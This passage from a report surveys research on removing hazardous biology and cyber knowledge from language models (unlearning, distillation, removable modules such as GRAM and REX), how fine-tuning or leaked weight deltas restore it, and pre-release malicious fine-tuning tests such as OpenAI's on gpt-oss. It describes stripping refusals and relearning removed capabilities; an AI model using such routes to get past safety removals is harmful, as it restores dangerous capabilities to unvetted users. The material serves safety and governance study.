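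In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on language models with 6 and 7 billion weights, using material such as scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics. They sorted the outcomes by whether brief further training restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning has also ruined the model's other abilities. In most cases they could restore the material. One method cut accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 71.0%, and retraining on that text brought it back to about 77%.

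Retraining on the forgotten text restored the lost capability fastest, while retained or unrelated text worked more slowly. Recovery is therefore slower where the hazardous data is hard to get, as it may be for parts of biology, but the developer can't rely on that scarcity alone. When Xu and colleagues made a loss permanent, they had usually badly damaged the rest of the model too, though they report one case in which targeted forgetting seemed irreversible without such damage.

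Training that brings the knowledge back may undo the removal delta or find a new set of weights that has the same effect. In the first case, further training would in effect reconstruct part of the secret file. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in two-layer networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. The networks learned logical formulas made of several clauses, each of which stood for one piece of knowledge. The researchers erased a clause, trained the network further, and compared the weight change d₀ that separates the erased network from the original with the weight change d_f made by the further training.

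They split d_f into a part that runs along the same line as d₀ and a part at right angles to it. The measure they report is the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole:

parallel fraction = ‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖

A fraction of 1 means all the movement lay along the line of the removal. For a clause with four variables, movement in a random direction would give an average fraction of about 0.42. Kodama and colleagues measured averages between 0.91 and 1.00, and those for the erased clauses were at least 0.97, even when the training data was unrelated to those clauses. The fraction is the same whether a network moves back towards the original or further away, but many of the networks recognised the erased clause again, so the movement was probably back towards the original.

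The erasure method strongly affected how often training on other clauses alone restored the erased one. Such training restored it in 83% of runs after the researchers subtracted a task vector, and in 46% after they used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material. Both methods had barely changed the original weights. When the researchers instead trained a new network to imitate the old one on the remaining clauses, the new network never recovered the erased clause from unrelated data.

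Networks this small are weak evidence about models with billions of weights, which Kodama and colleagues leave to future work. But their findings fit the results on images and language. If they hold more widely and the edit behind a secret removal delta is shallow, the delta gives its owner only a head start, because ordinary training already pushes the public model back towards the original.

### Removal that is harder to reverse

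In the image experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues found two predictors of how well an unlearned network would resist recovery. One was its distance from the original, which is the length of the removal delta. The other was whether the network kept working at every point on a straight line between the two sets of weights. If it did, the unlearned version was still in the same region as the original and tended to regain what it had unlearned. They therefore used weight-space regularisation, which adds terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights far from their starting point. Networks unlearned this way resisted recovery much better than those unlearned with methods that adjusted only the outputs or internal activations.

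Such a defence helps against someone who has only the public model, but not if the delta leaks, because subtracting the delta exactly reverses an edit of any size. The defence also makes the delta more valuable, because it makes other ways of recovering the knowledge harder.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue for moving the wanted abilities into a new set of weights. Their method uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the unwanted ability in the teacher, then distil the teacher into a student that starts from random weights. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that the teacher retains but no longer shows.

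One of their experiments shows why good behaviour on a test is not enough to establish that a capability has been removed. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a second one, which they call the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialised model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical to its own. A regulator who tested only the outputs of the three models at this point would have found almost no difference between them. But when the researchers taught each model Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds.

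The same pattern appeared when an unlearned model replaced the oracle as the teacher, and in a second set of experiments where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Distilled students were much slower to relearn the removed ability than models that had only been unlearned, and some were almost as slow as models trained from scratch on filtered data. They could still relearn it eventually, and someone with the hazardous data and enough computing power can teach it to a distilled model, as to any other.

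Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes. As α rises, less of the old model survives, which makes relearning harder and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

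This still takes a great deal of compute. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, 60–80% of a full run would be about 3.8 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations, if the proportion held at that size. A developer that was going to distil the model anyway would need much less extra compute. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly mixes the trained weights with random ones as part of unlearning. Another option is to keep hazardous knowledge in a separate module from the start of training.

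The evidence for distillation is weaker on hazardous subjects than on Korean and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, after unlearning the biology and cybersecurity topics in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack in every configuration they tried. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, because they distilled it on data amounting to 0.015% of its original training corpus. Developers have the data and compute to test that explanation at full scale.

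Distillation also changes which file the developer has to guard. With a fully distilled student, that file is the original model, which the developer can store with its other unreleased weights or delete. If the student's layers differ in size or number from the original's, no delta between the two models exists. If the models have the same shape, subtraction is still possible, but the result is a file as large as the model that records the differences between two largely unrelated sets of weights, and the developer would have no reason to create it. UNDO is an intermediate case, because part of the old weights survives the damage.

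## Hazardous knowledge stored in a removable module

Unlearning and distillation both start with a model whose hazardous knowledge is spread through its weights. Between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers published three methods, SGTM, GRAM and REX, that gather such knowledge in one part of the model so a developer can delete that part and keep the rest. SGTM and GRAM do this during the model's original training, while REX rearranges a finished model. The developer can also save the deleted part (the hazard module) and put it back later. A hazard module is therefore a deliberately made restoration delta, and its owner has to decide where to keep it and who may use it.

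### Reserving weights for one subject

All three methods use gradient routing, in which the label on each piece of training text determines which weights that text can update. In ordinary training, any text can update any weight. With gradient routing, a virology paper might update only the weights set aside for virology, so that the knowledge collects there.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small part of the network. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately.

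The model used all its weights to predict biology text, but the training program then set the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved ones changed. For a tenth of the other text, the program switched off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. It treated the remaining text as unlabelled and used it to update all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

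Labels on training text are never perfect, but SGTM tolerates many mistakes. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. In a smaller test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

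The removal was also hard to reverse. The Wikipedia model trained with SGTM needed fine-tuning on 92 million biology tokens before it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method used on Zephyr, needed only 13 million.

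Strong isolation made the complete model less useful, however. Before removal, the SGTM model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so it would have been a poor tool for an approved biologist. Looser settings raised that figure to 70% but made removal slightly less effective. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for WMDP scores to mean much, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

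### How GRAM works

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each hazardous subject its own module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add these modules to the MLP in every layer before training begins. The block then computes

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of activations entering the block and h_out is the list leaving it. E₁ is the core MLP, which learns general knowledge, and E₂ to E_N are the much smaller modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the core contributes 5 to some activation and the virology module contributes 2, the result is 7 with the module on and 5 with it off.

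Setting the virology switch to 0 in every layer has the same effect as deleting the module's weights, so removal requires no further training. Roland and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1, and the capability returned gradually as they raised the value, much as it does with the scaling factor λ in task arithmetic.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts are updated. The table gives the rules for the main experiment, with virology as the example. "Core" here means everything outside the modules, including the attention heads.

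| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Every part that made the prediction |
| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core in 50% of batches |

Turning on a random module for some general text trains the core to work with or without modules. The 50% figure for virology text is more surprising, because it means the core also learns from about half of the hazardous batches. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account by Anthropic, an AI company that collaborated on the research, describes the simpler case in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model learns from hazardous text.

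The researchers let the core learn from some hazardous text because strict isolation lowers performance. They measured performance with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means the two predict text on a subject equally well, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training. In a test on children's stories, always updating the core on the restricted topics, rather than never doing so, raised the ratio for general text from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio for the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

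### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is harmless but rare enough to stand in for specialised code, such as a company's private software.

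The researchers tested GRAM's core alone and with each module in turn. They compared these configurations with five models trained from scratch, each on the data for one configuration. GRAM's results were close to those of the five models on general text, on the subject it kept and on the subjects it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five.

LoRA adapters performed about as well as GRAM when attached one at a time. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. An ordinary adapter can therefore serve as a hazard module, and a rule that covered only specially built modules would miss it.

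GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, whereas adding all four adapters together made the model worse on every subject. Four modules that combine well give 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations from one run. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a 400-million-weight version with half of the labels removed, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

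Each module in the 800-million-weight model is small enough to copy in seconds. The model has 24 layers, and in each layer a module consists mainly of two matrices, one 1600 × 640 and the other 640 × 1600:

24 × 2 × 1600 × 640 = 49,152,000

A few additional values bring the total to about 49.2 million. At two bytes per value, the precision the researchers used in training, the file is about 98 megabytes. The ordinary 800-million-weight model takes about 1.6 gigabytes at the same precision.

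Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data along with the model. They always kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes, which had only one training run each. The researchers suspect the gap grows because small models learn mostly general features of language, which the core can learn from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific features. The module for the largest model has 351.3 million values, or about 703 megabytes.

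### How much fine-tuning GRAM resisted

To see whether an attacker could restore a removed subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from that subject, about 0.5 million tokens. Restoring the subject was about as hard with GRAM as with filtering. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, regained most of what it had lost. The paper gives exact figures for the children's stories, where fine-tuning on a smaller sample raised GRAM's average compute ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 and MaxEnt's from 0.84 to 0.98.

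The researchers describe this as a test against a limited adversary. They expect that someone with much more data or compute could recover part of the capability, even from a model trained on filtered data. Half a million tokens is indeed very little. The fine-tuning made at most 200 passes over them, which for the 5-billion-weight model comes to

6 × 5,000,000,000 × 524,288 × 200 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

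or less than two hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

The attacker's fixed sample size also complicates the finding that resistance improves with model size. The sample was more than a fifth as large as the original training data on the subject for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% as large for the largest. Bigger models may be harder to restore, but part of the improvement comes from giving the attacker a smaller share of the relevant text. Anyone able to collect a few thousand virology papers would have far more text than this test allowed.

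### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Developers can use SGTM and GRAM only when training a model from scratch, so neither method can be applied to existing models. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) address this limitation in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with REX (Relocating into Removable Experts). REX requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. One of the models they used, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the router picks eight for each token.

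REX begins by adding eight experts to every layer. To choose which existing experts to copy, the researchers count how often the router picks each one on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

Suppose the router picks one expert for 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones, and another for 20% of both. The first is a good candidate for copying because the difference is 7 percentage points. The router picks the second more often, but the difference is zero because that expert does general work. The researchers copy the eight experts with the largest differences and weaken the originals by a fixed factor, so that the originals compete less with their copies for hazardous text.

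Further training then separates the two groups of experts. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can update only the old ones. The program also keeps the router from sending general text to the new experts, so the old ones must handle it alone and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they no longer use. Both kinds of text train the router, which is subject to two penalties. One applies when the new experts get too small a share of hazardous text or too large a share of general text. The other applies when a new expert comes close to being picked for general text. Across the three models tested, the new experts' share of the routing on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

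The developer can then delete the new experts and their entries in the router, which is called excision. Since some hazardous knowledge remains elsewhere in the model, Jin and colleagues follow excision with a light round of RMU. The table gives Qwen3.5's percentage scores at each stage of the biology experiment.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
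| After relocation, module attached | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Module removed | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Module removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Same model with module put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Jin and colleagues' main result, from comparing the last two rows, is that removing the module lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. The public version scores 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5, and most of that loss is in subjects close to the hazardous one. Its average on ten biology and health subjects falls from 86.9% to 66.9%, so medical students and doctors would notice the change much more than other users.

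In the third row, deleting the new experts left the biology score at 62.9%, far above chance, so much of the knowledge was still in the part that the developer would publish. RMU caused the rest of the drop. The new experts do hold something specific to biology, because in a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, deleting randomly chosen experts barely affected the biology score.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brought back

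Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models and the alternatives on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers with the life-science material removed. REX's biology score on Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score for RMU on its own, the best of the nine other unlearning methods before fine-tuning, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's score.

The 42.8% figure depends on the researchers having put the module back before fine-tuning and removed it again afterwards. While the module was attached, the router sent biology-related text to the new experts, so much of what the model relearned about biology was stored in those experts and removed with them. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model has no module to attach.

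When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public version directly, its biology score rose to 63.0%, which is a better guide to what an outsider could achieve. As a share of the original model's accuracy above guessing, 42.8% is about 31%, 63.0% is about 65%, and RMU's 78.3% is about 92%. REX still has a clear advantage over RMU, but an outsider can recover more than half of the measured knowledge by training on text with no biology in it. An attacker with biology papers would probably recover more.

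The 63.0% is also almost the same as the 62.9% that remained before the RMU step. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.6% after direct fine-tuning and 64.3% before RMU. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU's effect and exposed the knowledge that relocation had left behind. Google's Gemma 4 did better, with 55.7% after fine-tuning and 70.2% before RMU, so this may not happen in every model.

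The results were more encouraging for cybersecurity, where the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 28.2% before direct fine-tuning and 35.9% after it, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

### What the teams published

Shilov and colleagues published their code. Roland and colleagues released their paper, code and a project site, and Jin and colleagues' paper links to GitHub and Hugging Face. Publishing the SGTM and GRAM code carries little direct risk, because the models in those experiments were small, and anyone who wants to use either method on a powerful model must first be able to train one.

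With REX, as with Zephyr, withholding the module would protect very little, because the original versions of all three modified models are already public. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the researchers kept the copied experts fixed during relocation and trained the router around them, so that module is little more than a slightly altered copy of experts from a public file, with new router entries.

A module from a powerful model that its developer never released in full would need real protection. However, Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

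### Who holds the module

Jin and colleagues assign custody of the hazardous experts to the party that releases the model. That party publishes a version without them and keeps the complete version for authorised users. Roland and colleagues mainly consider a company that runs its model on its own servers, keeps all the modules there, and turns on the ones each customer may use. They also suggest that developers could delete modules before releasing a model's weights.

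When a company runs the model on its own servers, customers don't need the module file. The company can log what approved users do, withdraw their access and fix mistakes. Someone who steals an approved user's account can query the complete model until the company notices, but cannot download the module. The company still has to protect the file from intruders and from its own staff, as it does the rest of its weights.

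The module is harder to keep secure when the core is public and approved users want to run the complete model themselves. A hospital or defence laboratory, for example, may refuse to send confidential data to an outside company. The developer could send these users the module, just as it could send them a removal delta, but every recipient would have to guard the file. Sending the module to a laboratory abroad might also require an export licence.

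A leaked module would be as hard to contain as a leaked removal delta. The developer could give each laboratory a slightly different copy to trace leaks, but, as with LLaMA, tracing a leak would not recover the leaked copies. The leaked file would become less useful as people moved to newer models. A core trained from scratch would have different weights, and the evidence on moving deltas between unrelated models suggests that an old module would probably work badly in it, if it fitted at all.

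Fine-tuning the public core gives much weaker protection. It normally leaves the number and size of the layers unchanged, so a leaked module would still fit, though how well it worked would depend on how much the core had changed. The closest evidence comes from REX, in which Jin and colleagues removed the module, altered the core with RMU, and then put the old module back. The biology score returned to 80.8% for Qwen3.5 (compared with 81.8% before the separation), 71.0% for Gemma 4 (compared with 76.2%), and 61.9% for Intern-S2 (compared with 79.4%).

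Even the poor fit in Intern-S2 was temporary. The complete model scored 78.6% after the 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning with the module attached. Someone with a leaked module could probably repair a mismatch the same way, without hazardous data. But RMU altered only a few layers, and Jin and colleagues did not test the module on a core that had been heavily fine-tuned without it. Roland and colleagues also don't know how training a model to follow instructions would affect GRAM's separation. A developer should assume that a leaked module would work in many, though perhaps not all, fine-tuned versions of its core.

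### Access for verified users

A hazard module is worth keeping because some people have a good use for it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for giving them access. A question about how a virus enters cells may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and a safety system that has only the question to go on cannot reliably tell them apart. Answering both may help the attacker, while refusing both blocks legitimate work.

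Wybitul proposes refusing such ambiguous requests by default and letting users unlock particular categories of knowledge by proving who they are. The developer and outside experts would sort sensitive topics by subject and risk, then set a verification step for each category. In the pathogen biology example, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR are rated moderate risk and require proof of identity, while information on viral surface proteins is rated high risk and requires a biosafety certificate.

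A company could enforce these categories with refusals and filters, but the model would still have the knowledge, and a user who got past the filters could reach it. With modules, the version offered to the general public would lack much of that knowledge. Modules also make access more precise. As Roland and colleagues point out, companies that vet users today usually give them access to a whole model, so a virologist who needs one restricted subject receives all of them. With GRAM, the virologist could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one.

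AE Studio, the company where most of the GRAM team work, also makes a commercial case, quoting Fortune magazine's prediction that laboratories could sell one model with different capabilities unlocked for different customers. It also argues for building a leading American open-weight model without the dangerous capabilities. AE Studio was promoting its own research, and the open-weight proposal needs much stronger evidence about what remains in the core, because no one can vet users or monitor requests once the weights are public.

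Verification confirms a person's identity and training, but not their intentions. A qualified scientist can misuse knowledge, and so can anyone who steals the scientist's password. Strict certificate requirements would reduce that risk but also exclude students, independent security researchers and scientists in countries without a recognised certificate. Categories help with this trade-off because a company can reserve its strictest checks for the few topics that need them.

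The remaining objections concern the public version, which anyone can use without verification. Its core may still contain too much hazardous knowledge, and REX's results show this most clearly. GRAM's core learns from some hazardous batches by design, and SGTM lets the core learn a little from unlabelled hazardous text. Labels can reduce the problem, but hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap. Anthropic considers this overlap the deeper open problem, because some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

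Users could also supply the knowledge that the core lacks. Someone might give it virology papers and ask it to work from them, or a capable model might derive the missing facts itself. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this. Roland and colleagues reply that a company running a closed-weight model can watch for such requests, and that making an attacker supply the knowledge is no worse than providing it. The monitoring argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which users can run in private. Removing knowledge from these models mainly means that an attacker has to find the right papers, and removal will become less useful as models get better at using what they read.

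Each method also has practical drawbacks. With SGTM and GRAM, a developer has to choose the hazardous subjects before an expensive training run and cannot easily add one recognised later. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would complicate production systems enough that leading developers might prefer to avoid it. REX lets the developer choose later, but it works only on mixture-of-experts models and has so far left more hazardous knowledge behind.

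A developer with no approved users can avoid the custody problem by filtering out the hazardous text before training, so no module ever exists. It could also train with modules and then destroy them, which may suit a developer with poorly labelled data, because SGTM and GRAM handled missing labels well. Destroying a module is final only if the developer also deletes the module's backups and every saved copy of the complete model, since any one of these would be enough to recover it.

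## Fine-tunes made to test a model before release

Developers also create hazardous weights when they test what other people could do to a model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so testing only the released version can miss much of the risk. Before release, the company can fine-tune the model for harm and measure how dangerous it becomes. This test produces a second, more dangerous set of weights, which the company must decide whether to keep, share or delete.

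### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They used a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a million dollars or more on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

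The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

The researchers wanted to know how much the release would add to what attackers already had, so they compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing the public version's refusals.

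The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

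Fine-tuning gpt-oss for cybersecurity improved it very little. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

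Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and OpenAI considered this when deciding to release it. They had not fine-tuned the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

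### What the fine-tuned weights contain

Subtracting the original weights from the biology version would give a delta that mostly removes refusals and adds some skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its better use of a web browser. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released model scores zero because it refuses, while the fine-tuned one scores above the expert baseline. Much of the knowledge this delta makes available is therefore already in the public weights.

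Wallace and colleagues state that they do not release the fine-tuned weights, and they describe their method only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. They do not discuss in the main text whether OpenAI kept or deleted the weights, or which employees could use them.

Anyone who stole the delta could add it to the public model. The researchers had started from a slightly earlier version than the one OpenAI released, but the experiments on OLMo 2 suggest that a delta usually works on a neighbouring version. The thief would save the cost of computing and data collection, and would benefit from OpenAI's training methods. The saving would be small for someone who only wanted to remove refusals, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

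The fine-tuned model was on average less capable than o3, which also limits how much harm a leak of its weights could do. If it had reached the High level, OpenAI would have needed to protect those weights much more strongly and would have had a strong reason not to release gpt-oss, the base model that a thief would need.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful text, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, so a model can evidently learn a lot of biology from half the data.

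In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered more aggressively. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strongest filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let many harmless ones back in. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

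The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, far above chance, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

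To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout its course of about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, added after a model's main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. REX had also proved vulnerable to ordinary text, though the models and data differed too much for a close comparison.

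The attack was still cheap. By the usual formula it took

6 × 6,900,000,000 × 305,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. Each run lasted 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get than compute, since they relied on 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had already collected. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review with many of the field's leading researchers among its authors, consider it unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back much.

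As with hazard modules, users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers made this harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered model and versions with strong, weak and very weak filtering. They also released copies saved before the final stage of training and versions with circuit breakers added, but withheld the documents that the filters had removed. As with Zephyr, publishing both the filtered and unfiltered models added little risk, because they are all weaker than other public models of their size.

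If a powerful filtered model had no public unfiltered version, the removed documents would be sensitive, and so would any test fine-tune trained on them. Such a fine-tune would contain knowledge that the public model lacked, whereas the gpt-oss fine-tune mainly brought out knowledge already in the model. Better filtering therefore makes the public model safer but leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous fine-tune to protect.

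### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported the results of removing hacking material from the training of a much larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3, the company's earlier open-weight model, with much more training.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's account of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in a general dataset and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. Since K3.1 Pro builds on K3, the removal would not have affected what K3 had already learned.

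Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

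| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot says it wanted to avoid extending the limits of AI hacking ability with an open release, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also kept the model below DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have beaten by almost five points. But 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download and run without supervision.

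If Moonshot still has the version that scored 90.5%, subtracting the released weights from that version's weights would give a restoration delta. If that delta leaked, anyone could use it to raise the released model's score on this test by 9.5 points. The delta from K3 to K3.1 Pro adds 47.7 points on the same test, and Moonshot released it as an ordinary upgrade. A rule that covered only deltas made to restore a removed capability would not have covered this much larger increase.

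Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing 9.5 points. One obstacle is the model's size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, and few academic groups could afford to fine-tune a model that large.

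Fine-tuning would probably recover at least part of the difference. OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking failed mainly because the model was generally a poor agent, whereas K3.1 Pro is far better at long coding tasks. Its hacking ability also grew partly as a by-product of broad training, so further training on ordinary code might raise it again. Government evaluators have the resources to test this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability in July, before its weights were released.

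### Keeping, sharing and deleting test fine-tunes

Few developers report tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, and only OpenAI's described an attempt to tamper with the model before release. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Casper and colleagues call for much more such testing, with a wider range of fine-tuning settings and other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or deleting some of its weights.

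If developers and outside evaluators follow this advice, they will produce many additional hazardous versions of models. Casper and colleagues do not propose rules for storing, sharing or deleting them. Even for the models themselves, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards on when or how to release advanced weights.

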